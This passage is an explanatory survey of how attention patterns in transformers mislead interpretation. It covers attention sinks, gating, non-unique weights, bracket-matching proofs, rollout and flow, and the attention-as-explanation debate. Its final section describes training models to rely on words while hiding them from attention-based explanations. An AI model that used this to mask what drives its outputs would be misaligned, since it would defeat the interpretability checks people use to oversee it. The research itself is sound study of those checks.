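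This account is compatible with the idea of idle heads, since a head that does nothing mixes nothing. In their literature review in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) note a different view, that sinks store information for later use. The first token cannot store anything about the rest of the text, because it attends only to itself. It can still supply a constant signal, and the attention it gets can vary with the text. Sinks at later positions, such as the punctuation tokens that are sometimes sinks in Llama 2, can hold information about what came before them.

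Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tested whether later tokens would use information placed in the first token. At a single layer, they let the first token attend to the whole prompt before the model began its answer. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 points in four models that handle images and text. The gains are about as large as the reported standard deviations, so they are modest evidence that the model can use the sink as an information channel. The change also weakened the sink and moved attention towards the prompt's content.

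### What happens when the architecture changes

If sinks exist because softmax forces heads to attend to something, letting heads attend to nothing should remove them. The simplest way to do this is to add 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way, but it still relied on real initial tokens. Its perplexity fell from 19.90 to 18.01 when they kept four of those tokens instead of one.

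A more flexible version gives each head h a learned sink score b_h:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b_h) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

The company MiniMax tested a learned sink parameter in a 10-billion-parameter pilot model (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*). In some heads the learned sink took most of the idle weight, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and MiniMax left the parameter out of its final design, which lets each query read only selected blocks of text. When the developers stopped forcing the selector to include the first block, the selector learned to include that block anyway.

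These results are consistent with Ran-Milo's theorem, under which softmax models need a sink for the task but other models may still form one. They show that giving heads an alternative doesn't always prevent a sink. The details of the sink may also differ between architectures. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced it to three parts that work together. The first MLP gives the first position's vector a few extremely large entries. The key matrices convert these entries into keys that match the query bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. Every later token therefore gives the first position a high score, regardless of the text.

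Their interventions support this. Replacing the first position vector with the second cut the average weight on the first token from 56.3% to 1.7%, while erasing the first token's identity left it at 56.1%. Removing the query bias cut the weight to 25.1%. But other models lack query biases or GPT-2's type of position vector and still have sinks, so a remedy targeting one of these parts may not work in those models.

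Gated attention has been more successful. Qiu and colleagues multiply each head's weighted sum of values by a gate computed from the residual stream at the reading position:

gated output = σ(W_g x_i) ⊙ Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here W_g is a learned matrix, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 silences the head wherever its attention goes. The researchers trained several variants of their 15-billion-parameter model:

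| Gate | Weight on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for each head and entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Applied to the values before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Does not depend on the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

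The gate removes most of the sink only if each head has its own gate and the gate's value depends on the query token. When the gate can't fall below 0.5, it can't shut off the head's output, and the sink hardly changes. We would expect this if sinks are mainly a way for heads to do nothing. But perplexity improved even with this restricted gate, so gating has benefits beyond removing the sink.

The "largest activation" column gives the size of the largest entries in the residual stream, averaged over layers. Gating the value vectors removed most of these extreme activations but still left nearly 30% of attention on the first token. This is evidence against some researchers' view that extreme activations cause sinks.

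Sinks did little harm at the text lengths the models were trained for. On RULER at 32,000 tokens, models scored 79.8 with gates and 79.5 without. After the models were adjusted to handle 128,000 tokens, the scores at that length were 58.8 with gates and 31.7 without. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the sink adapts poorly to the adjustment, but they have no rigorous explanation.

Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect of gating on sinks in models of about one million parameters, which are probably too small to provide much evidence about large ones. They report that Kimi K3, a recent model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in the layers that attend to the whole text.

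### Reading a pattern that contains a sink

On a heat map of an attention pattern, a sink appears as a bright first column. This often means that the head is dormant and does almost nothing, rather than that the first token is important. Sinks also distort summary statistics. A dormant head's attention has very low entropy, so a search for sharply focused heads will find many dormant ones, and an average over all heads will mostly show attention to the first token.

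Hiding the first column and rescaling the remaining weights makes the map look more informative, but can also mislead. In the example at the start of this section, the other tokens share about 4% of the weight when the input contains nothing the head responds to. After rescaling, a token with 2% would appear to have almost half the weight, even though the head's output is very small. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector avoids this error because small contributions stay small.

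A bright first column also shows only how the head behaves on the text being examined. Someone who examined the Llama 2 head only on Wikipedia articles would conclude that it has no function and miss what it does on code.

Attention patterns can still be misleading after sinks are removed from the architecture. In a model with gated attention, a head can put most of its weight on a meaningful word while its gate is close to zero. The head then contributes almost nothing to the output, but its pattern looks like that of an active head, so the two can only be told apart by checking the gate.

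## Why training does not favour readable patterns

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers. Both had four layers, with one attention head per layer, and a vocabulary of 13 tokens: the ten digits, "+", "=" and "?". One was an ordinary transformer. The other could close individual attention edges (the links from a token to an earlier token within one head), and its training also penalised open edges. Both models predicted the sums correctly.

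In the ordinary model, information about each digit spread over all positions, which made the algorithm extremely hard to work out. The penalised model's attention looked like addition on paper. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the two digits to be added. In the second layer, it attended to the carry, if there was one. For 27 + 15, the tens digit of the answer attends to the 2 and the 1 in the first layer, then to the carry from 7 + 5 in the second. For 21 + 15, there is no carry to attend to.

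Ordinary training gave the first model no push towards the readable method. The usual training loss is

L = −Σ_t log p(correct token at position t)

The attention weights affect the loss only through the predicted probabilities. If two sets of parameters give the same predictions on every training text, they have the same loss, even if a person can follow the attention patterns of only one of them. Which set training finds then depends on factors such as the random starting values and the details of the optimiser. The starting point probably favours diffuse attention, because an untrained head's scores differ little and its weight is widely spread. Concentrating the weight lowers the loss only as far as it improves the predictions. Adding a penalty on open edges gives the set with fewer open edges a lower total loss.

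The evidence from the addition models is limited to patterns for a few example sums. These show that a readable solution exists but not how the ordinary model adds, since the penalty may have produced a different algorithm. When Draye and colleagues applied their method to the language model GPT-2, it partly reorganised the computation instead of just removing unimportant edges.

### Different weights, same output

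Even a single head can produce the same output with different attention patterns, because its output is a weighted average and different weights can give the same average. Suppose a head reads from three tokens whose values are 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 2, so the rest of the model receives the same number in either case. Yet someone reading the weights would conclude from the first set that the middle token is irrelevant, and from the second that it is the only one that matters.

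Different attention rows can give the same output even though softmax can't produce exact zeros. Any row of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t), with t between 0 and 0.5, gives an output of 2, including the uniform row, where t is 1/3. Adding a small multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their sum nor the output.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a general version. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Suppose a position can read from n tokens and each value vector has d_v entries. A change c_1, …, c_n to the weights has no effect on the output if

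Σ_j c_j v_j = 0 and Σ_j c_j = 0

The first condition gives d_v equations, one for each entry of the value vectors, and the second adds one more. There are n unknowns, so the solutions form a space with at least n − d_v − 1 dimensions. In the example above, n is 3 and d_v is 1, which leaves one dimension, the direction (1, −2, 1). With 64 entries per value vector, as in BERT, such changes must exist once a position can read from 66 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, there are at least 935 independent changes.

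The changed weights must also stay non-negative. A small enough change always meets this condition, because softmax weights start above zero. But if nearly all the weight is on one token, the other weights are already close to zero and can't decrease much, so the largest allowed change can be tiny. The result therefore matters most for diffuse rows.

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two became less correlated as texts got longer. The attention sinks on separator tokens in BERT's middle layers disappeared in effective attention, so the weight on those tokens had no effect on the heads' output. But effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention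 Matrices* (2024) proposes another projection that also makes the weights unique but keeps them a probability distribution.

A good objection to the original proof is that it shows other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could compute them from its queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that attention scores are dot products of fairly short vectors. If queries and keys have 64 entries, the table of scores for a text has rank at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent.

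Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on a one-layer model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens, they randomly generated 1,000 alternative patterns with the same output. Every alternative required a table of scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced it. But a random table almost always has the highest possible rank, so the test could easily have missed rarer alternatives that the head can produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof implied, but still not guaranteed to be unique.

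They also tried making the value vectors as long as the token embeddings, with 512 entries. This made the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens, and with short keys the models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on ten text-classification datasets. Making the weights unique therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least on fairly easy tasks. But it doesn't make a pattern readable, because the only weights that produce a given output may still be spread over hundreds of tokens.

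Both analyses hold the head's output fixed, but training does not. A head can write a quite different output to the residual stream without changing the model's predictions if later layers adjust to it.

### Many ways to match brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies this larger freedom on a task simple enough for exact proofs. The model reads strings of brackets of several types and predicts the next bracket. Brackets must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. Mathematicians call the set of valid strings a Dyck language. After "[()", the next token can be "]" or a new opening bracket, but not ")".

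To predict which closing bracket is allowed, a model has to track the last unmatched opening bracket. A programmer would use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears. In the corresponding attention pattern, each position attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen patterns like this in trained models, and others had shown mathematically how a transformer could use them.

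Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer doesn't need this pattern. They considered two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. For such a model to predict optimally at every length, its second layer must satisfy what they call the balance condition: a matched pair of brackets must add nothing to the attention output. The proof runs as follows:

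1. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket but still has an unmatched opening one. Insert β copies of a matched pair, such as "()". The correct next closing bracket stays the same.
2. Let S be the vector that one inserted pair adds to the attention output before the softmax division, and let v be the contribution of everything else. The total is v + βS.
3. A normalisation step then rescales this total to a fixed length. If S is not zero, the result approaches the direction of S as β grows, and v disappears from it.
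4. Only v carries the information about which bracket is unmatched, so the model must fail on long enough strings. S must therefore be zero.

As long as no bracket's value vector vanishes in the normalisation, the two brackets of a pair can cancel for every query only if the difference between their attention scores is always the same. This condition is also sufficient if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and the MLP after the attention layer is large enough. It restricts how a bracket's score relates to its partner's but hardly restricts how the head divides its weight between pairs, so the head can favour one bracket type or depth, or treat all brackets alike.

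A transformer can track open brackets even with completely uniform attention. Suppose the value of an opening bracket is a vector that stands for its type and depth, the value of its partner is the negative of that vector, and the value of the start token is zero. For the string "([]", the four values are 0, a, b and −b, and their average is a/4. With another twenty "[]" pairs at the end, the average is a/44. Normalisation gives both averages the same length, and the MLP can read from either that a round bracket is open at depth 1. Every weight in the last row of the longer string's attention pattern is 1/44, so the pattern doesn't show how the model finds the open bracket. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy.

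In this example, the model solves the task exactly with a diffuse attention pattern. The head collects information from all the tokens, and the value vectors and the MLP sort it. Sharpening the head's attention would not improve the model's predictions.

A second theorem covers models that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N. In these models, the leftover effect of a matched pair, relative to the rest of the attention output, must shrink at least as fast as 1/N. But the requirement for "nearly optimal" is very strict. With two bracket types and an even chance of opening or closing, the loss must be below a small constant times (1/16)^N. Few trained models are likely to get that close on long strings, so we can infer little from the theorem about what ordinary training produces.

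Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, single-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on similar strings. Most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack, and the patterns changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and even the random starting values.

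To measure this variation, the researchers trained each type of model from 40 random starting points and compared the patterns on one string of 16 brackets. They added up the squared differences between all corresponding weights. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 between randomly generated patterns. Models that solve the same task almost equally well can therefore differ nearly as much as random tables do. (The random figure is not a maximum, since two heads that put all their weight on different tokens would differ by 2 in a single row.)

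The variation fell to 0.24 in one design where the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth. A restrictive architecture can thus lead training to similar patterns, though they need not be stack-like.

All these models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. During training, Wen and colleagues put nested, matched brackets in front of a string and added a penalty for any resulting change in the predictions, since matched brackets should make no difference. This brought the models closer to the balance condition and made them more accurate on long strings. So a training objective can reward learning a more general rule without rewarding a readable pattern.

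### Readable patterns that mislead

A pattern can also look meaningful when it has nothing to do with the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input by outputting the bracket already at each position, and it reached more than 96% accuracy. One layer attended to particular bracket types, another attended to closing brackets, and a third avoided one type of bracket. These patterns are easy to describe, but none of them helps explain copying. The residual stream already carries each bracket to the output, so the model can copy without attention. In another model, some heads attended to the current position, which does fit the task. These are selected examples, so they show that misleading patterns occur but not how often.

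Looking at a single weight matrix can fail in a similar way. Wen and colleagues proved that a large enough transformer with random weights very probably contains a close approximation of any given smaller transformer, which one can extract by setting some of the weights to zero. Only some of the large network's layers need to compute the smaller transformer's function, and the others can pass their input on almost unchanged. Because these other layers can be at any depth, two extracted models can compute different functions and still share any one matrix you choose. This rules out a general guarantee that one matrix reveals what the whole model does. Matrices in trained models may still be informative, since the proof only shows what is possible in oversized random networks.

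Studying the whole network avoids this mistake, but several explanations may still fit the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined multilayer perceptrons that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network.

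### Why a threshold doesn't recover the important edges

Simplifying a diffuse pattern by deleting every edge below some threshold can remove an edge that the prediction depends on, as *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) explains. If a prediction depends on only one earlier token, a model with ordinary attention can be accurate as long as that token gets some weight, even if other tokens get more.

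Suppose a head gives the needed token a weight of 0.10 and three irrelevant tokens weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15. If the irrelevant tokens have value vectors of zero, the output is one tenth of the needed token's value vector, and a later layer can multiply it by ten. Removing edges with weights below 0.2 deletes the only needed edge and keeps two irrelevant ones, and any threshold low enough to keep the needed edge keeps all four. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would single out the needed token here, but it would fail if the irrelevant tokens had large values that cancelled each other out.

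Lei and colleagues tested the idea on models that predict how objects in a scene will move. Each object is a token, and an edge should exist only where one object currently influences another. They compared an ordinary transformer with SPARTAN, their model that can close edges and has a penalty on open ones. They counted how many edges differed from the correct set:

| Scene | Wrong edges, ordinary | Wrong edges, SPARTAN | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, SPARTAN |
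|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, a simple ball game | 6.37 | 1.51 | 8.83 | 8.60 |
| CREATE, a physics simulation | 6.29 | 1.17 | 265.5 | 246.6 |
| Recorded road traffic | 10.6 | 6.84 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The two models predicted about equally well, but the ordinary one had many more wrong edges, even though the researchers chose its threshold by comparing the results with the correct edges, which would be impossible in practice. The traffic result is less certain because people labelled the "correct" edges there subjectively.

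Some of the wrong edges may accurately describe spurious connections that the ordinary transformer had learned, so the test doesn't show that thresholding misrepresented the model. The correct edges describe what happens in the scene, but a model may use objects that have no influence there. The ordinary transformer seems to have done this, because its prediction error changed much more than SPARTAN's when Lei and colleagues removed irrelevant objects.

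The risk of deleting needed edges also seems limited in large language models, where keeping about 1% of the attention scores usually preserves most of the performance. But many of the remaining edges may still be unnecessary.

### Readable patterns without a penalty

The proofs show only that good predictions don't guarantee readable patterns, not that ordinary training can't produce them. Wen and colleagues make the same point about their own results, and researchers have found many heads in language models with recognisable patterns.

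In some simple settings, gradient descent even favours concentrated attention. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) analyses a softmax attention model in which training adjusts the vector that determines the attention scores but not the vector that reads the output. Under certain conditions, training keeps lengthening the score vector in a direction that separates one token per input from all the others by the widest possible margin. This increases the differences between scores, so attention converges on that token. In this setting, moving weight to the most useful token keeps improving the prediction, which lowers the loss. But *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) notes that most such results concern the attention weights of a single layer. They don't show that the heads of a deep model will divide up a task in a way people can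 follow.

Unpenalised attention can still be concentrated, as it is in several models trained on addition. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a two-layer model for four-digit sums. Its first layer shows a staircase pattern in which matching digits attend to each other, and one head in the second layer moves the information needed for the carry. *Position Coupling* (2024) reports a similar split in a one-layer model with two heads. One head's pattern fits adding digits without carries, and the other's fits predicting the carry. That model had extra help because digits with the same place value shared a position label.

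The number of heads can also affect how readable the patterns are. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer model for five-digit addition worked with two, three or four heads, but that its patterns were easiest to interpret with three. These patterns showed which digits each head read from and that the model worked out the answer from the highest digit to the lowest, but not what each head calculated or how the heads' results combined into a sum.

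## Does a large attention weight mean the word mattered?

People often explain a model's answer by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. This can be misleading, because the word with the most weight may not contribute most to the head's output, and the vector at each position may no longer mainly represent the word there.

### Large weights on small vectors

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector, and these vectors differ in length. Let f(x_j) be the vector the head would write if it put all its weight on token j, which is the token's value vector multiplied by the output matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution by the length of its term in the sum:

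‖a_ij f(x_j)‖ = a_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

In the "milk" row of the earlier example, "drank" has a weight of 0.64 and "cat" has 0.24. If f(x) has a length of 0.1 for "drank" and 1 for "cat", their contributions are 0.064 and 0.24. "Cat" then contributes almost four times as much as "drank", even though it has less than half the weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to all 144 heads of BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Separator tokens, commas, periods and the special token at the start of each text received large weights but generally contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). The separators with the most weight therefore tended to have the shortest vectors, as expected of attention sinks. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so long and short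 vectors occurred at all weights.

Rare words also had longer vectors than common ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words mostly by giving them shorter vectors, which an attention map doesn't show. In a German-to-English translation model, the researchers could also match words with their translations more accurately by using contributions instead of weights.

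This measure, often called value-weighted attention, is clearly better for describing one head. But it still overrates large contributions that cancel each other out, and it doesn't show whether later layers use the head's output.

### Positions that no longer stand for their words

The second assumption is safest in the first layer, where each position holds little besides its own token. In later layers, each position also contains information that earlier heads have moved there from other positions.

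An attention weight can be large even when the word itself didn't matter. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" because it was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had written at that position.

Luger and colleagues found that this head tends to attend from one thing to another when the two do not belong together, which they call same-set suppression. From "Madrid", it attended to the footballer Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. They then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

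The effect comes from the query and key matrices. In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head converts them to queries and keys, the average is −0.47, while the average for cities in other countries is about 0. The attention score is a dot product, so a country's own cities get low scores.

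The Zambian text fits this rule only in part. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 for "Zambia". Substituting each of the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27, higher than for Zambia but still far below the original, so something else about "Ivory Coast" must have contributed. Luger and colleagues also found that many of the head's natural examples did not clearly fit the rule, and some were not about places.

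To find out how common the mismatch between positions and words is, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, compared attention weights with a measure based on gradients. A gradient shows how strongly a small change in one quantity affects another. For a head's output o_j at position j and an earlier vector x_i, they define the contribution of i as

c_ij = ‖∂o_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂o_j/∂x_k‖

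The contributions sum to 1, like attention weights. The researchers computed them on 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens, because attention weights can be non-unique in longer texts.

Attention and contribution agreed well when x_i was the vector that entered the head, with an average correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. When x_i was the original word vector at the bottom of the model, they agreed less in deeper layers. After four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. A BERT attention pattern therefore shows fairly well which positions a head reads from, but in later layers it is a poor guide to which words influence the head.

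BERT's early layers attended mostly to preceding tokens and its later layers mostly to following ones. The later layers still drew fairly evenly on the original words from both sides, because the following tokens already contained information about the preceding ones. Someone looking only at the attention weights might wrongly conclude that the later layers neglected the preceding text.

Pascual and colleagues also found that heads attending to separator tokens were collecting information from the whole text, because BERT stores general context at those positions. This is compatible with the finding that separators contribute little. A separator can hold information about many words while the head passes on very little of it. The gradient measure doesn't show how large the head's output is, because it only divides the head's influences into shares.

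### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to combine the attention weights of all layers into one estimate for each input word. Both first average the weights over the heads of a layer. They then mix this average pattern W with the identity matrix I to allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward:

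A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Attention rollout treats each entry of A as the share of information that passes along a link. To find how much information from a given word reaches the top layer, it multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the products. This is the same as multiplying the layers' matrices together.

Take an invented two-layer model that reads "Zambia was great". In the first layer, "Zambia" attends only to itself, "was" puts 0.8 on "Zambia" and 0.2 on itself, and "great" puts 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on the three words in order. Mixing in the identity matrix turns these rows into (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). In the second layer, "great" has weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which become 0.05, 0.4 and 0.55. Three paths lead from there back to "Zambia":

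0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.265

The same calculation for the other words gives the third row of this table:

| At "great" in the second layer | Zambia | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weight | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After mixing in the identity | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Attention rollout | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.440 |
| Attention flow | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In the raw weights, "was" gets eight times as much attention as "Zambia". Rollout gives them nearly equal values, because much of the information the second layer takes from "was" came from "Zambia".

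Attention flow treats the entries of A as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow between the top position and each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "Zambia", the three paths can carry 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, so its flow is their sum, 0.55. The method calculates each word's flow separately, so the results need not sum to 1. They tend to be more even than rollout values. They also take much longer to compute, because the amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

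Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer without a causal mask. They had trained it to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets", where the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. These are the average rank correlations with that measure over 2,000 sentences:

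| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was nearly useless in the middle layers, where its weights were almost uniform. In the first layer, it did about as well as attention rollout over all six layers, which supports the idea that mixing information across tokens is the main problem.

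The improvement from rollout and flow nearly disappeared in a larger, pretrained model. When DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, classified the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This test used only 100 examples, but it gives little reason to trust rollout or flow on large models.

Both methods are rough because they ignore value vectors and MLPs and assume that attention supplies half of each new vector. If most heads in a layer are dormant, attention supplies much less than half. In models with a causal mask, both methods also favour the first tokens, because more positions can read from them. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using either method on such models.

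*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the original tests of rollout and flow compared them only with raw attention, and never used a benchmark where the important words are known independently of the model. It proposes tracing relevance scores backwards through the network and combining them with gradients. This gives a separate map for each possible answer, whereas rollout gives the same map for every answer because it uses only the attention weights.

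### Attention is not explanation

The best-known debate on this question began with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. Most of the studies used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each word can contain information about the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors and passes it to a classifier. Even with only one attention layer, the attention weights still applied to mixtures of words.

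Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first condition, they compared attention with gradients and with the change in the prediction after removing each word. They used Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. The ranges below cover the two classes of each task:

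| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, word removal | Averaging model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model processes each word separately before the attention layer, so each word's vector contains no information from the other words. Its much higher correlations suggest that the BiLSTM's mixing of information between words, not attention itself, causes most of the disagreement.

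There is no natural threshold for how high these correlations should be, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor word removal gives the true importance of a word. A rank correlation could also be low because many irrelevant words are ranked in arbitrary order. But gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average, although the same noise should have lowered their correlation too.

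To test the second condition, they kept the trained model's word vectors and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that prediction by a median of 0.006. Across the tasks, they often found nearly opposite weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering.

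When the model predicted diabetes, however, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the record were strong evidence for the diagnosis, so the model had to attend to them. Where the evidence is spread over many words, different weights can easily give the same prediction.

### Removing the most attended words

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights show which vectors matter to the layers after attention. They tested non-transformer classifiers with five or ten classes on product and film reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Some models used recurrent networks, others used convolutions that mix only nearby words, and some did not mix words at all before the attention layer.

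In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith set selected attention weights in text classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the classifiers again. Removing the item with the most weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. One reason may be redundancy. If several sentences in a question mention sport, the model can still classify the question as being about sport after losing one of them.

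To allow for this, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. They ranked the items either by attention weight or by the gradient with respect to that weight. If a ranking reflects importance, few removals should be enough. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking took fewer removals on more than half of the texts. In each of the 16, it took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it took more.

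In recurrent models that attended to individual words, the decision often did not change until a large fraction of the hundreds of words had been removed. It changed much sooner in the convolutional models and sooner still in the models without mixing, where attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. This is probably the best evidence in the debate for the role of mixing, because the models differed mainly in how far information could travel before the attention layer.

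Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. They tested only the final attention layer, and they warn that the results may differ for self-attention with several heads.

### Attention is not not explanation

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) raised two main objections to Jain and Wallace's second test. The first was that Jain and Wallace chose the alternative weights separately for each text instead of taking them from a trained model. The second was that an explanation can be valid even if another one is possible. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will give almost the same result.

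Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained BiLSTMs with uniform attention weights and compared them with BiLSTMs that learned their weights, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On the hockey and baseball posts, the uniform model scored 0.934 and the learned one 0.942. On a second news task, the scores were 0.960 and 0.964. The difference was larger on the diabetes task, at 0.706 against 0.775. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations in text classification came from the hockey and baseball posts, where attention barely improved the score, so those correlations are weak evidence about models that depend on attention.

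Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original model's predictions with attention weights as different from the original's as possible. This answers the objection that no real model would produce such weights. They succeeded on all four remaining tasks without losing accuracy, but the weights differed less than weights chosen separately for each text. They therefore agree that attention can be manipulated but think the earlier result was exaggerated.

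Finally, they tested whether the weights pointed to useful words. They trained a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation and averages the results using weights taken from elsewhere:

| Source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
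| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best on three of the four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. The comparison with the last row is less convincing for diabetes, because the model trained to differ had fallen to 0.690 at that setting. More importantly, a word can be useful to a second classifier without being the reason for the BiLSTM's prediction. The test shows that attention can find relevant words, which makes it a plausible explanation but not necessarily a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same distinction and advise against treating attention as the only true explanation of a prediction.

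### Models that hide what they use

A model can also learn to rely on a word while giving it almost no attention. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − total attention on forbidden words)

The penalty, scaled by λ, is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 1. Unlike most experiments in this debate, these included a transformer, BERT, as well as BiLSTMs and a simple model that attends directly to word vectors.

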